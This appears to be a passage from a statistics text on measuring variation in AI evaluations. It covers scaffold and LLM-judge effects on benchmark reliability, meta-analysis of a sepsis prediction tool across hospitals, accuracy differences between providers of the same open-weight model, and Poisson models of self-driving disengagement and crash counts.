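Public submissions show larger differences, but these are harder to interpret. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyzes the leaderboard of SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. For scaffolds that appeared with several models, the median gap between models was 12.0 points. The comparison is rough because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of models or scaffolds compared. Teams also put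 different amounts of effort into their entries and tune scaffolds for particular models.

The paper then models each score as the sum of a scaffold effect and a model effect, which explains 98.9% of the variance. This is little evidence that the effects are additive, because the fit estimates 16 coefficients from only 20 scores, covering ten scaffolds and seven models.

Scaffolds may matter less for stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports SWE-bench scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, across six scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a much more elaborate one. But scores from two scaffolds are likely to span a smaller range than scores from six, and the 34-point drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a newer model can still depend heavily on its scaffold.

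In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 customer-service tasks with one scaffold and 6 with another. The few-shot scaffold widened the gap between two Claude models from one task to three, but each model attempted each task only once.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Ndzomga that covered 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks. When the scaffold changed, predictions of absolute scores got worse, but the rank order stayed stable. This fits the formulas if all models share most scaffold effects.

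### Pooling benchmarks

Models also have strengths on particular benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues fitted a second statistical model to all nine benchmarks together, with one term for these strengths and another for how well a model and scaffold work together on a particular benchmark. The error from both shrinks with more benchmarks.

Their estimated standard deviations, in log-odds, were 0.78 for lasting differences between models, 0.52 for model-by-benchmark, 0.36 for model-by-scaffold and 0.55 for all three together. Squaring these gives 0.61, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.30. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, a single benchmark then has a reliability of

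0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.46

With nine benchmarks, the 0.27 and the 0.30 each fall to 0.03, and reliability rises to 0.76. In Hardy and colleagues' own projection, which holds the total number of tasks fixed, reliability rises from about 0.44 to 0.75. Most of the remaining error comes from the general fit between model and scaffold.

Spreading tasks over more benchmarks could also save money. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of 0.71. These projections treat benchmarks as interchangeable draws from one population, but benchmarks are not interchangeable. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the pooled reliability more than removing any other benchmark, so adding a benchmark that separates models poorly might improve reliability very little.

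Hardy and colleagues tested the pooled ranking against four benchmarks they had left out of the model. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Held-out benchmark | Models compared | Simple average of scores | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (calling software tools) | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
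| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The pooled model did better than the simple average in all four comparisons, but on little data. Six models make only 15 pairs, so the gap on τ²-bench amounts to four pairs. The interval for each difference included zero. The simple average is also a weak baseline, because only nine of the 54 models appear on every benchmark and an average of raw scores favors models that were tested on the easier ones. Some of the gain may therefore come from adjusting for difficulty, which a much simpler method could do.

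Pooling benchmark scores helps only if differences between models carry over from one benchmark to the next. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models with four scaffolds on four safety benchmarks. Changes in model rankings between benchmarks made up 59% of the random variance, and the reliability of an overall safety score was 0.25. With so few models, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the overall score could be nearly useless or very reliable.

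### Should scaffold differences count as error?

People use complete systems, so a ranking that averages over scaffolds may describe products that nobody would buy. Companies also develop models and scaffolds together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with its developer's own scaffold than with a public one. For a customer who will use that pairing, the gain is a real difference in performance, and the relevant figures are the system reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994.

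Those figures apply only to new tasks of the same kind and a system that doesn't change, but real scaffolds do change. *Coding Agents Have Converged* found five cases in which someone submitted the same scaffold and model more than once. The median gap between the best and worst submission was 5.4 points. The largest was 23 points, for a scaffold that solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks in its three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

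High system reliability also comes partly from bad scaffolds. If half the entries use a scaffold that lowers every model's score by 34 points, almost any set of tasks will separate the two halves. The reliability coefficient will then be close to 1, even though the benchmark may not show which of the two best systems is better.

Other readers need to know about the model itself. A company that writes its own scaffold has to choose a model without seeing the combination on any leaderboard, so differences between models that persist across scaffolds are its best guide. A safety evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do needs an estimate for the best scaffold that someone is likely to build, rather than an average over scaffolds or a score from one product. Scores can vary widely with the effort put into drawing out a model's abilities. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a forecasting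 study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little such effort and 62.2% with a lot.

### Language models as graders

Many benchmarks use tasks such as writing essays, giving advice or holding a conversation, which cannot be graded with an answer key. Evaluators often grade these with another language model, usually called an LLM judge. The judge is not part of the product customers receive, so any effect of its preferences on the ranking is error, whether the benchmark ranks models or systems.

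Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this error with 42 systems, made by combining 14 models with three prompt configurations. Nine judges scored each system's answers from 0 to 5, three times each. The questions came from three public benchmarks and a set that he had screened for questions on which systems differ. The formula has the same structure as before, with judges in place of scaffolds. Under a single judge, as the number of questions grows, the reliability approaches

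σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]

Adding more questions cannot raise this ceiling. A judge who is equally strict with every system does not distort a ranking. The system-by-judge term covers judges who favor particular systems or use the scale differently.

Its height depends on which judges the analyst includes. Anand included three of the nine to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a copy of another judge accessed through a different provider. He treats the other six, all current models, as the more realistic panel.

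| Question set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, from nine | Judges needed for 0.8, from six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Screened questions | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers of judges assume 30 questions and three repeats. With a single judge, none of the four question sets reaches the conventional threshold of 0.8 based on the nine-judge panel, but three do based on the six current judges.

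The scoring instructions mattered about as much as the panel. When the questions, systems and judges were matched, replacing Anand's general instructions with MT-Bench's, which include a ten-point scale and some reference answers, raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. It also cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

When Anand treated the 14 models as the object instead of the 42 combinations of model and prompt, MT-Bench's ceiling under the nine-judge panel fell from 0.600 to 0.404. Prompt configuration accounted for more than half of the variance between systems on that benchmark.

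### Why pairwise comparison is more reliable

Anand's ceiling almost disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions, and 11 systems remained after he dropped incomplete data. The variance was 0.0801 between systems and 0.0011 for the system-by-judge interaction, which puts the ceiling at 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000).

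A plausible reason is that judges choosing between two answers have no scale to use differently. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much judges' use of a scale can differ. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions, and each scored all five models' answers from 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B gave averages between 7.87 and 8.02, with itself tied for first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave averages from 5.99 to 8.68 and ranked Qwen last. If each judge had only picked the better answer, the size of these gaps would not have mattered.

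Pairwise comparison has a different bias, which favors the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. That difference is larger than the median of 7.0 points among 53 improvements in win rate that Anand collected from published papers. Running every comparison in both orders balances out the bias but requires twice as many judgments. Anand's pairwise test was also small, and it included some old, weak models that any judge could tell apart. Without those models, the ceiling was still 0.954 to 0.974.

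### Repeats, panels and shared errors

Anand's study repeated judgments to measure how consistent each judge was, but the requests passed through a service that stored responses and returned the stored copy whenever it received the same request again. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical, so the variance between repeats appeared to be zero. Anand noticed the problem because he had recorded an identifier for each response. A researcher who had saved only the scores could easily have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

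*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that data from one judge with one prompt cannot reveal that judge's error. For such data, KR-20, a traditional reliability statistic for yes-or-no marks, might be 0.52. A judge who made no errors could get the same value, because the statistic largely reflects how much the answers differ from one another.

A panel of several judges helps most if they make different errors. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between model families as within them, after adjusting for differences in how judges used the scale. A panel from one family is therefore less independent than a panel of the same size from several families. Using the same model through two providers adds almost no independence, since two such copies disagreed 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different current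 models did.

Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges, so that each scores an equal share of the answers. With five judgments per question on MT-Bench, a single judge chosen at random ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of simulated repetitions. Rotation cut this to 20% with the same number of judgments. These rates are high partly because the top two models were nearly tied, only about 0.03 points apart when averaged over all five judges. On MindEval, a test of mental health support with a clearer winner, a single judge changed the top model in 20% of repetitions and rotation never did.

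Neither rotation nor a larger panel removes an error that all the judges share. If every judge prefers long answers, systems that write them will score higher each time, and the formula will count their advantage as signal. Anand found that length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. Anand also compared judges' rankings of article summaries with those of human experts. Using more questions and judges raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but Kendall's tau with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

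Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found that 16 language models shared errors on a harder task, rating the quality of teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with trained human observers' ratings. The models' ratings were also poorly related to how much the teachers' students went on to learn, and keeping only unanimous ratings made that relationship worse.

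## The same system at different sites

A hospital considering buying a prediction system usually has only other hospitals' results to go on. The same software may differ in accuracy between hospitals because the patients, the staff's habits or the settings differ. Analysts estimate this variation by treating each site as a small study in a random-effects meta-analysis, a multilevel model that medical researchers use to combine separate studies.

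### The model

The analyst needs one result from each site and the standard error of that result. The equation is the one for repeated training runs, with sites in place of runs:

yₖ = μ + uₖ + eₖ

Here yₖ is the accuracy measured at site k, and the site effects uₖ have variance τ². Each site's own data give the variance of its sampling error, sₖ², which is larger at a hospital with few patients.

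The estimate of the overall mean, μ, is a weighted average in which each site has the weight

1 / (τ² + sₖ²)

Suppose τ is 0.04, and two hospitals have standard errors of 0.01 and 0.04. The first hospital's weight is 1.9 times the second's. If τ were zero, it would be 16 times as large. The weights are closer when τ is 0.04 because measuring one site more precisely doesn't reduce the variation between sites.

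Clinical studies usually measure accuracy by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### The average hospital and the next one

In an invented example, nine hospitals use the same system. Their mean AUC is 0.70, τ is 0.04, and each hospital's standard error is 0.02. The standard error of the mean is √((0.04² + 0.02²) / 9), or 0.015.

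A 95% interval for the mean is 0.70 ± 2.36 × 0.015, or about 0.66 to 0.74. (The multiplier is 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96 because nine hospitals give only a rough estimate of τ.) This interval is for the average over many hospitals, so a tenth hospital needs a different one, called a prediction interval:

μ ± 2.36 × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the mean. The prediction interval is 0.70 ± 0.10, so the true AUC at the new hospital could be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.80. Testing the system at hundreds of hospitals would shrink SE almost to zero, but the interval would still run from about 0.62 to 0.78.

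### Why I² does not measure the size of the differences

Many meta-analyses report I², the share of the observed variation that comes from true differences between sites. The calculation starts with Cochran's Q:

Q = Σ (yₖ − ȳ)² / sₖ²

I² = (Q − (K − 1)) / Q

K is the number of sites and ȳ is the average of their results, weighted by 1/sₖ². If the sites did not truly differ, Q would average about K − 1. A negative I² counts as zero. In the invented example, the variance of the nine measured AUCs is 0.002, so Q is 8 × 0.002 / 0.0004 = 40, and I² is 32 / 40 = 80%.

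When the sites' estimates are equally precise, I² is approximately τ² / (τ² + s²), so it depends on the number of patients as well as on how much the hospitals differ. In the table, the hospitals differ exactly as much as before, and only the amount of data changes.

| Patients per hospital | Each hospital's standard error | τ | I² | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixteenth as many | 0.08 | 0.04 | 20% | 0.58 to 0.82 |
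| As in the example | 0.02 | 0.04 | 80% | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Sixteen times as many | 0.005 | 0.04 | 98.5% | 0.60 to 0.80 |

Hospital records can cover hundreds of thousands of visits, so an I² above 95% is common, whether the differences between studies are small or large. *AI/ML driven prediction of COPD exacerbations and readmissions*, which combines 13 studies of a chronic lung disease, gives a mean AUC of 0.774 and an I² of 99.5%. Its τ² is 0.0026, so τ is about 0.05 and the prediction interval is roughly 0.66 to 0.89. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* has a lower I² (95.6%) but a wider prediction interval (0.64 to 0.97) for the eight studies that tested models on outside data. Both reviews pool different models, so these spreads include differences between models as well as between sites.

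### Sepsis prediction in US hospitals

The best-known case of one system used at many hospitals is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released the first version in 2018. In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared the tool's performance across nine US hospitals in one network. They linked the differences to how complex the patients' illnesses were and how common sepsis was.

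*Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pools those nine hospitals with others and reports a mean AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70, I² 99.7%). With I² so close to 100%, the standard error of the mean is almost exactly τ/√K. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.023, so with at least nine sites τ must be about 0.07 or more. The AUC at a further hospital could then be anything from about 0.5, which is no better than chance, to about 0.8.

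Even that range may be too narrow, because the review treats every hospital in a multi-site study as independent, and hospitals in one network may share policies and software settings. Adding a third level to the model, for networks, would account for this.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The last two columns of the table use the score cutoff that catches 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

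| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 5.9% | 39% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 7.1% | 44% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.7% | 72% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 2.2% | 60% | 35 | 20% |

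Each AUC has a 95% interval no more than 0.02 wide, so chance in which patients were sampled explains almost none of the spread. The four AUCs give a τ of about 0.046. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites of its own. Of the four here, two are above that range and one is below it. Four sites are too few to predict the AUC at a fifth, since the usual formula gives an interval from 0.65 to above 1, the maximum possible AUC.

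The ranking of sites depends on the measure. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a larger share of flagged patients had sepsis in Oregon, because sepsis is about three times as common there. Emory has a higher AUC than Oregon when each visit counts once, but a lower one (0.76 against 0.79) when every score during the stay counts separately. An alert threshold copied from another hospital could also work badly, since a threshold of 14 catches 60% of cases in Michigan, while Emory needs a threshold of 37 to catch the same share.

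It is debatable whether the four hospitals used the same system, because each fine-tuned the model on its own past patients before using it and so had its own set of parameters. The first version, run in the background on the same patients, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, nearly twice the spread of the second. Local fine-tuning may have narrowed the gap between sites, but Epic also changed the type of model and its inputs, and Wong and colleagues had no untuned copy of the second version for comparison.

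All four sites used the same definition of sepsis. Other studies use different definitions, which can create differences in results that have nothing to do with the hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) scored one model against three common definitions and reported AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. That range is almost as wide as the range between Wong and colleagues' sites.

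A system can also rank patients equally well everywhere and still give the wrong level of risk. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* checked one prediction model hospital by hospital. I² was 0% for the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but 83.4% for calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average predicted risk with the actual rate of bad outcomes. Most of the variation in calibration came from one hospital with few patients, so it may partly be chance. It still matters to a doctor who acts on a stated risk of 30%.

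### One language model, many providers

Anyone can download an open-weight language model, so many companies sell access to the same one. These providers are sites in the statistical sense, as hospitals are. Each hospital has its own patients, but a tester can send identical questions to every provider. A difference between two providers' results therefore can't come from one of them getting harder questions.

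The same model can perform differently from one provider to another for many reasons. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, compares providers with a copy of the model that it runs itself from the official weights. Some providers compress the weights to save memory, some cut answers off too early, and others mishandle the model's requests to use software tools. On a tool-use test of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, some providers scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference copy. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

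Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* reports overall accuracy at 15 providers, ranging from 78% to 104% of the reference. The standard deviation is about 7 points, or 4 without the two lowest providers (78% and 81%). Some of the remaining variation must be noise, because a provider that runs the model faithfully should beat the reference only by luck. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, the published intervals come from repeated runs on fixed questions, with only 25 questions in the long-document test. The intervals therefore exclude uncertainty about how a provider would do on new questions.

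*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models through competing providers on school mathematics, general knowledge and programming. One poor provider likewise accounts for much of the spread.

| Model | Mathematics (150 questions) | General knowledge (150 questions) | Programming (100 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 94–96% | 85–91% | 91–92% |
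| Gemma-3-27B | 93–95% | 78–80% | 84–85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76–85% | 64–68% | 59–70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56–96% | 78–84% | 63–84% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95–97% | 77–84% | 85–89% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 96–97% | 80–81% | not reported |

Only two cells in the table contain a provider that is clearly worse than the others. Both are for Llama-3.3-70B, and the same provider has the lowest score in each. It also had the lowest general knowledge score of the eleven providers, at 78%. But their scores ranged over only 6 points, which could easily be chance, since each score is based on 150 questions and has a standard error of about 3 points. Someone who checked only general knowledge would have missed a fault that lowered mathematics scores by up to 40 points. A bell-shaped random effect fits such providers about as poorly as it fits training runs that split into success and failure.

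*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organization Epoch AI, reports differences between providers for every open model the organization tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The article calls the provider the largest source of variation in evaluation results, though it also says the scaffold has the largest effect on agent benchmarks. Failed requests complicate the comparison between providers, because Epoch AI retried them up to three times and then marked them wrong. An overloaded provider therefore looks less accurate, which is fair for a customer who needs an answer but misleading about the model.

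The fault can also lie between the customer and the provider. Epoch AI reached Amazon's service through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and the setting for reasoning effort did not arrive correctly, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three effort levels. Amazon has the highest accuracy of the 15 providers in Artificial Analysis' list. Providers also change over time. When He and colleagues repeated their measurements after 13 and 43 days, the cheapest acceptable provider had changed in 4 of 17 comparisons and then in 2 of 18. Most changes were due to availability, and one was due to a drop in quality.

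Before estimating τ, an analyst should check that the providers are serving the same model. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to everyday questions. It confirmed the advertised model at 92 of 96 OpenRouter endpoints (a provider's access point for one model). One of the four exceptions looked like the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remain unexplained. The fourth appeared to be Google's Gemma 4 served under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The provider denied this but did not explain why it billed for Gemma's token counts.

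### Explaining the differences with site characteristics

Once τ shows that sites differ, the natural next step is to ask which sites do better. Meta-regression adds a characteristic of the site, xₖ, to the equation:

yₖ = β₀ + β₁xₖ + uₖ + eₖ

The uₖ now cover only the differences that xₖ leaves unexplained. If τ² falls from 0.0016 to 0.0004 when the characteristic is added, the characteristic accounts for (0.0016 − 0.0004) / 0.0016 = 75% of the variance between sites. The remaining τ is 0.02, so even when a hospital's xₖ is known, its AUC is uncertain by at least about 0.04 either way.

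The four health systems in the sepsis study show how easily this can mislead. Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences, including that two sites were tertiary centers, which treat the most complex cases. Dividing the sites into tertiary centers and others accounts for about 85% of the variance between their AUCs. The share of visits with sepsis accounts for about 65%, as does the share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department. Each characteristic alone seems to explain most of the variation because the three are correlated. With only four sites, we cannot tell which one matters, and an irrelevant characteristic could do nearly as well by chance.

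A characteristic may also explain very little of the difference between sites. He et al. compared providers' prices with their performance for each model and task. The median rank correlation between price and accuracy was +0.05, while that between price and response time was −0.61. Providers that charged more tended to respond faster but showed little tendency to be more accurate.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) analyzed 890 published results for language models that score schoolchildren's short answers to ten questions. Predictors such as model size, type of architecture and whether a question tested reading accounted for about 24% of the total variance in agreement with human scorers. Adding random effects for the studies, models, training methods and questions raised this to about 88%. Most of the variation therefore came from lasting differences among them that the measured predictors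 did not capture.

### When the relation reverses inside each site

The relationship between two variables across sites may be the opposite of their relationship within each site. Suppose three hospitals use the same AI system to draft notes, and staff review some of the drafts before filing them. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Hospital | Share of drafts reviewed in three different weeks | Filed notes with errors in those weeks | Averages |
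|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 20%, 30% | 3%, 2%, 1% | 20% reviewed, 2% with errors |
| B | 40%, 50%, 60% | 5%, 4%, 3% | 50% reviewed, 4% with errors |
| C | 70%, 80%, 90% | 7%, 6%, 5% | 80% reviewed, 6% with errors |

Across the hospitals' averages, a review rate 10 points higher goes with an error rate 0.67 points higher. Within each hospital, the same increase in review goes with an error rate 1 point lower. An ordinary regression on all nine weeks shows a 0.5-point increase in errors, which might lead an analyst to advise hospitals to stop reviewing. The likely explanation is that hospitals with harder cases get worse drafts and therefore review more of them.

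To separate the two relations, the analyst splits the predictor into the site's average and each week's departure from it:

yₖₜ = β₀ + β_B x̄ₖ + β_W (xₖₜ − x̄ₖ) + uₖ + eₖₜ

Here t is the week and x̄ₖ is the average review share at hospital k. The between-site slope β_B is +0.067 per point of review, and the within-site slope β_W is −0.10. A multilevel model that includes only the unsplit xₖₜ estimates a blend of the two slopes, even if it has a random effect for hospital.

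This calculation requires several observations per site. A meta-regression on one result from each hospital can estimate only β_B, and using that slope to infer what happens inside a hospital is the ecological fallacy.

Hardy's data contain a reversal of a similar kind. In his simplest analysis, larger models agreed less with human scorers. In analyses with separate random effects for the study, the model and the training method, larger models agreed more. A plausible reason is that researchers tend to fine-tune small models for the task and merely prompt large ones, so a comparison that mixes the two approaches penalizes size. (Hardy advises readers to rely only on the direction of his coefficients and not on their magnitude.)

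Pooling data can also hide a relation that exists in only some of the groups. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined nine services within one hospital. Blood pressure and platelet counts did not differ significantly between patients with and without sepsis across the whole hospital, but they did in some services. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the variables were significantly related to sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so these percentages are not a direct measure of how much the strength of the relations differs between services.

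### Why site predictors are not causes

Hospitals and companies choose their systems, thresholds and, to some extent, patients, often for reasons related to the outcome. For example, a hospital that gets too many false alarms may raise its alert threshold. Hospitals with high thresholds could then have more false alarms than those with low thresholds, even though raising the threshold reduces false alarms at any one hospital.

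A provider could look slow in usage records because of the requests it attracts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of real requests to open-weight models. Customers with long documents choose providers that accept long inputs, and long inputs take more time to process. Li and colleagues therefore avoid attributing longer delays to a provider unless they can compare the same model on similar requests.

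Splitting within-site from between-site effects removes only the differences between sites that stay constant over time. If staff in the invented hospitals reviewed more drafts in weeks when they had already noticed more errors, the within-site slope would be biased too. Adjusting for more site characteristics helps with the measured ones, but the sepsis study shows how closely such characteristics can overlap.

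A more reliable method is to change only one thing. Artificial Analysis found that low-scoring providers generally produce shorter outputs. It could test whether a limit on output length causes the low scores by imposing that limit on its own reference copy. A hospital network could introduce a new alert threshold at its hospitals in random order, then compare how results change at each hospital with how they change over the same period at hospitals still using the old threshold.

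## Incident counts across operators and deployments

Each hospital in the previous section had a measured accuracy. For crashes, data leaks and other incidents, an analyst usually has only a count from each operator. Counts need a different statistical model because they can't fall below zero, their chance variation grows with their size, and they depend on how much people used the system.

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which describes independent events that are equally likely in every mile or hour of use. For operator j,

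Nⱼ ~ Poisson(μⱼ), with log μⱼ = α + log xⱼ

Here Nⱼ is the number of incidents, μⱼ is the expected number, xⱼ is the exposure, and e^α is the incident rate. The offset, log xⱼ, has a coefficient fixed at 1, so doubling the miles doubles the expected incidents. If we add a term βt, with t in months, the rate changes by a factor of e^β each month.

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a count expected to be 100 will typically differ from that by about 10. The two invented operators in the first section had 12 crashes in one million miles and 20 in four million. The ratio of their rates is 2.4, and the standard error of its logarithm is √(1/12 + 1/20), or 0.37. The 95% interval for the ratio is 1.2 to 4.9, which suggests that the first operator's true crash rate is higher.

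### When counts vary more than chance allows

Real incidents rarely fit these assumptions. A faulty software update or a month of bad weather can raise the rate for a while, and one incident can lead to another. The counts then vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, which is called overdispersion. Analysts measure it with

φ = [Σ (N − μ̂)² / μ̂] / (number of counts − number of fitted parameters)

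where μ̂ is the fitted value for each count. A φ near 1 is consistent with the Poisson model, and a φ of 2 means twice the expected variance.

The simpler treatment, quasi-Poisson, keeps the estimated rates the same and multiplies every standard error by √φ. If φ is 2 for the two operators, the interval for their ratio widens to between 0.9 and 6.6, so the difference could be due to chance.

The gamma-Poisson model, also known as the negative binomial, explains the extra variation instead. It gives each operator its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values. If that distribution has shape k, then

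variance of the count = μ + μ²/k

The μ is chance, and μ²/k comes from lasting differences between operators. The standard deviation of the true rates is 1/√k times their mean, so a k of 4 means that operators typically differ from the average by about 50%. (The same model can also estimate each operator's rate, with shrinkage.)

The table shows the standard deviation of a count as a percentage of its expected value.

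| Expected incidents | Poisson | Quasi-Poisson, φ = 2 | Gamma-Poisson, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 16 | 25% | 35% | 56% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 51% |

Quasi-Poisson and gamma-Poisson agree for small counts but differ for larger ones. Under quasi-Poisson, an operator's observed incident rate gets closer to the average rate as it drives more miles. Under gamma-Poisson it doesn't, because an operator with a high underlying rate still has a high rate after a million more miles. Quasi-Poisson is therefore better for analyzing month-to-month noise in one operator's counts, and gamma-Poisson for estimating what the next operator's rate might be.

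### Disengagements in California, 2017 to 2019

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that test self-driving cars to report the miles they drive and their disengagements. A disengagement is an exit from self-driving mode, for example because the safety driver takes over. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analyzed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. They fitted a Poisson model to each company's monthly counts, with miles as the exposure and a separate trend for each company.

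| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | φ | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval for the change over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −47% to +13% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −68% to −44% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −94% to −53% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −36% to +89% |

The last column converts their monthly slopes and quasi-Poisson standard errors into yearly changes. Waymo has the most disengagements but the lowest rate, so ranking the four by raw counts would put it last.

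Waymo's rate seemed to be falling, but the evidence was borderline. The slope was −0.021 per month on the log scale, with an ordinary Poisson standard error of 0.011, so the interval for the annual change ran from a 40% fall to a 1% rise. Multiplying the standard error by √2.03 raises it to 0.016 and widens the interval to between a 47% fall and a 13% rise. The best estimate is still a fall of about 22% a year, because the correction doesn't change the slope. Pan and colleagues conclude that the right response for Waymo was to keep monitoring rather than report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI still hold after the correction.

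For a company with all 24 months of data, chance alone would keep φ between about 0.5 and 1.7 most of the time. Cruise and Zoox are well inside that range. Waymo and Pony AI are outside it, though the range is rough for Pony AI, which had fewer than two disengagements a month. The quasi-Poisson model does not identify the source of the extra variation. Pan and colleagues suggest clustered months, changes in the fleet or a different mix of routes. They name the negative binomial model as an alternative but did not fit one.

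The differences between companies are harder to interpret than the trends. Zoox's rate is seven times Waymo's, but The Robot Report, a trade publication, notes that each company decides what counts as a disengagement. A company that counts every cautious takeover will look worse than one that counts only technical failures. Comparing a company with its own past avoids this problem only if its definition stays the same.

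These data are also old, and disengagements are not crashes. A safety driver may take over when nothing would have gone wrong, and a car may do something dangerous without anyone taking over.

The California DMV (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the DMV's figures to criticize Nuro, which had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, compared with 103 in 210,544 miles in 2024. This is a 3.2-fold increase in the rate per mile. Overdispersion is unlikely to explain the increase, since φ would have to be about 25 for the 95% interval to include no change. But the increase could reflect a worse system, harder test routes or a broader definition of disengagement, and these explanations can't be separated with a model of counts.

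### Crash rates by city and operator

Crashes with injuries are closer to what the public cares about, and counting them depends less on a company's own definitions. Waymo publishes its driverless miles and crash rates, most recently up to June 2026. The crash counts in the table are the published rates multiplied by the miles, and the next column gives the counts expected if all five cities had the same rate.

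| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Expected at one shared rate | Per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 62 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 56 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 45 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 14 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

The highest rate is 65% above the lowest, but φ across the cities is about 1.6. Chance alone would produce at least this much spread about 18% of the time. The excess over chance would correspond to a standard deviation between cities of about 13% of the average rate, but the true standard deviation could easily be zero.

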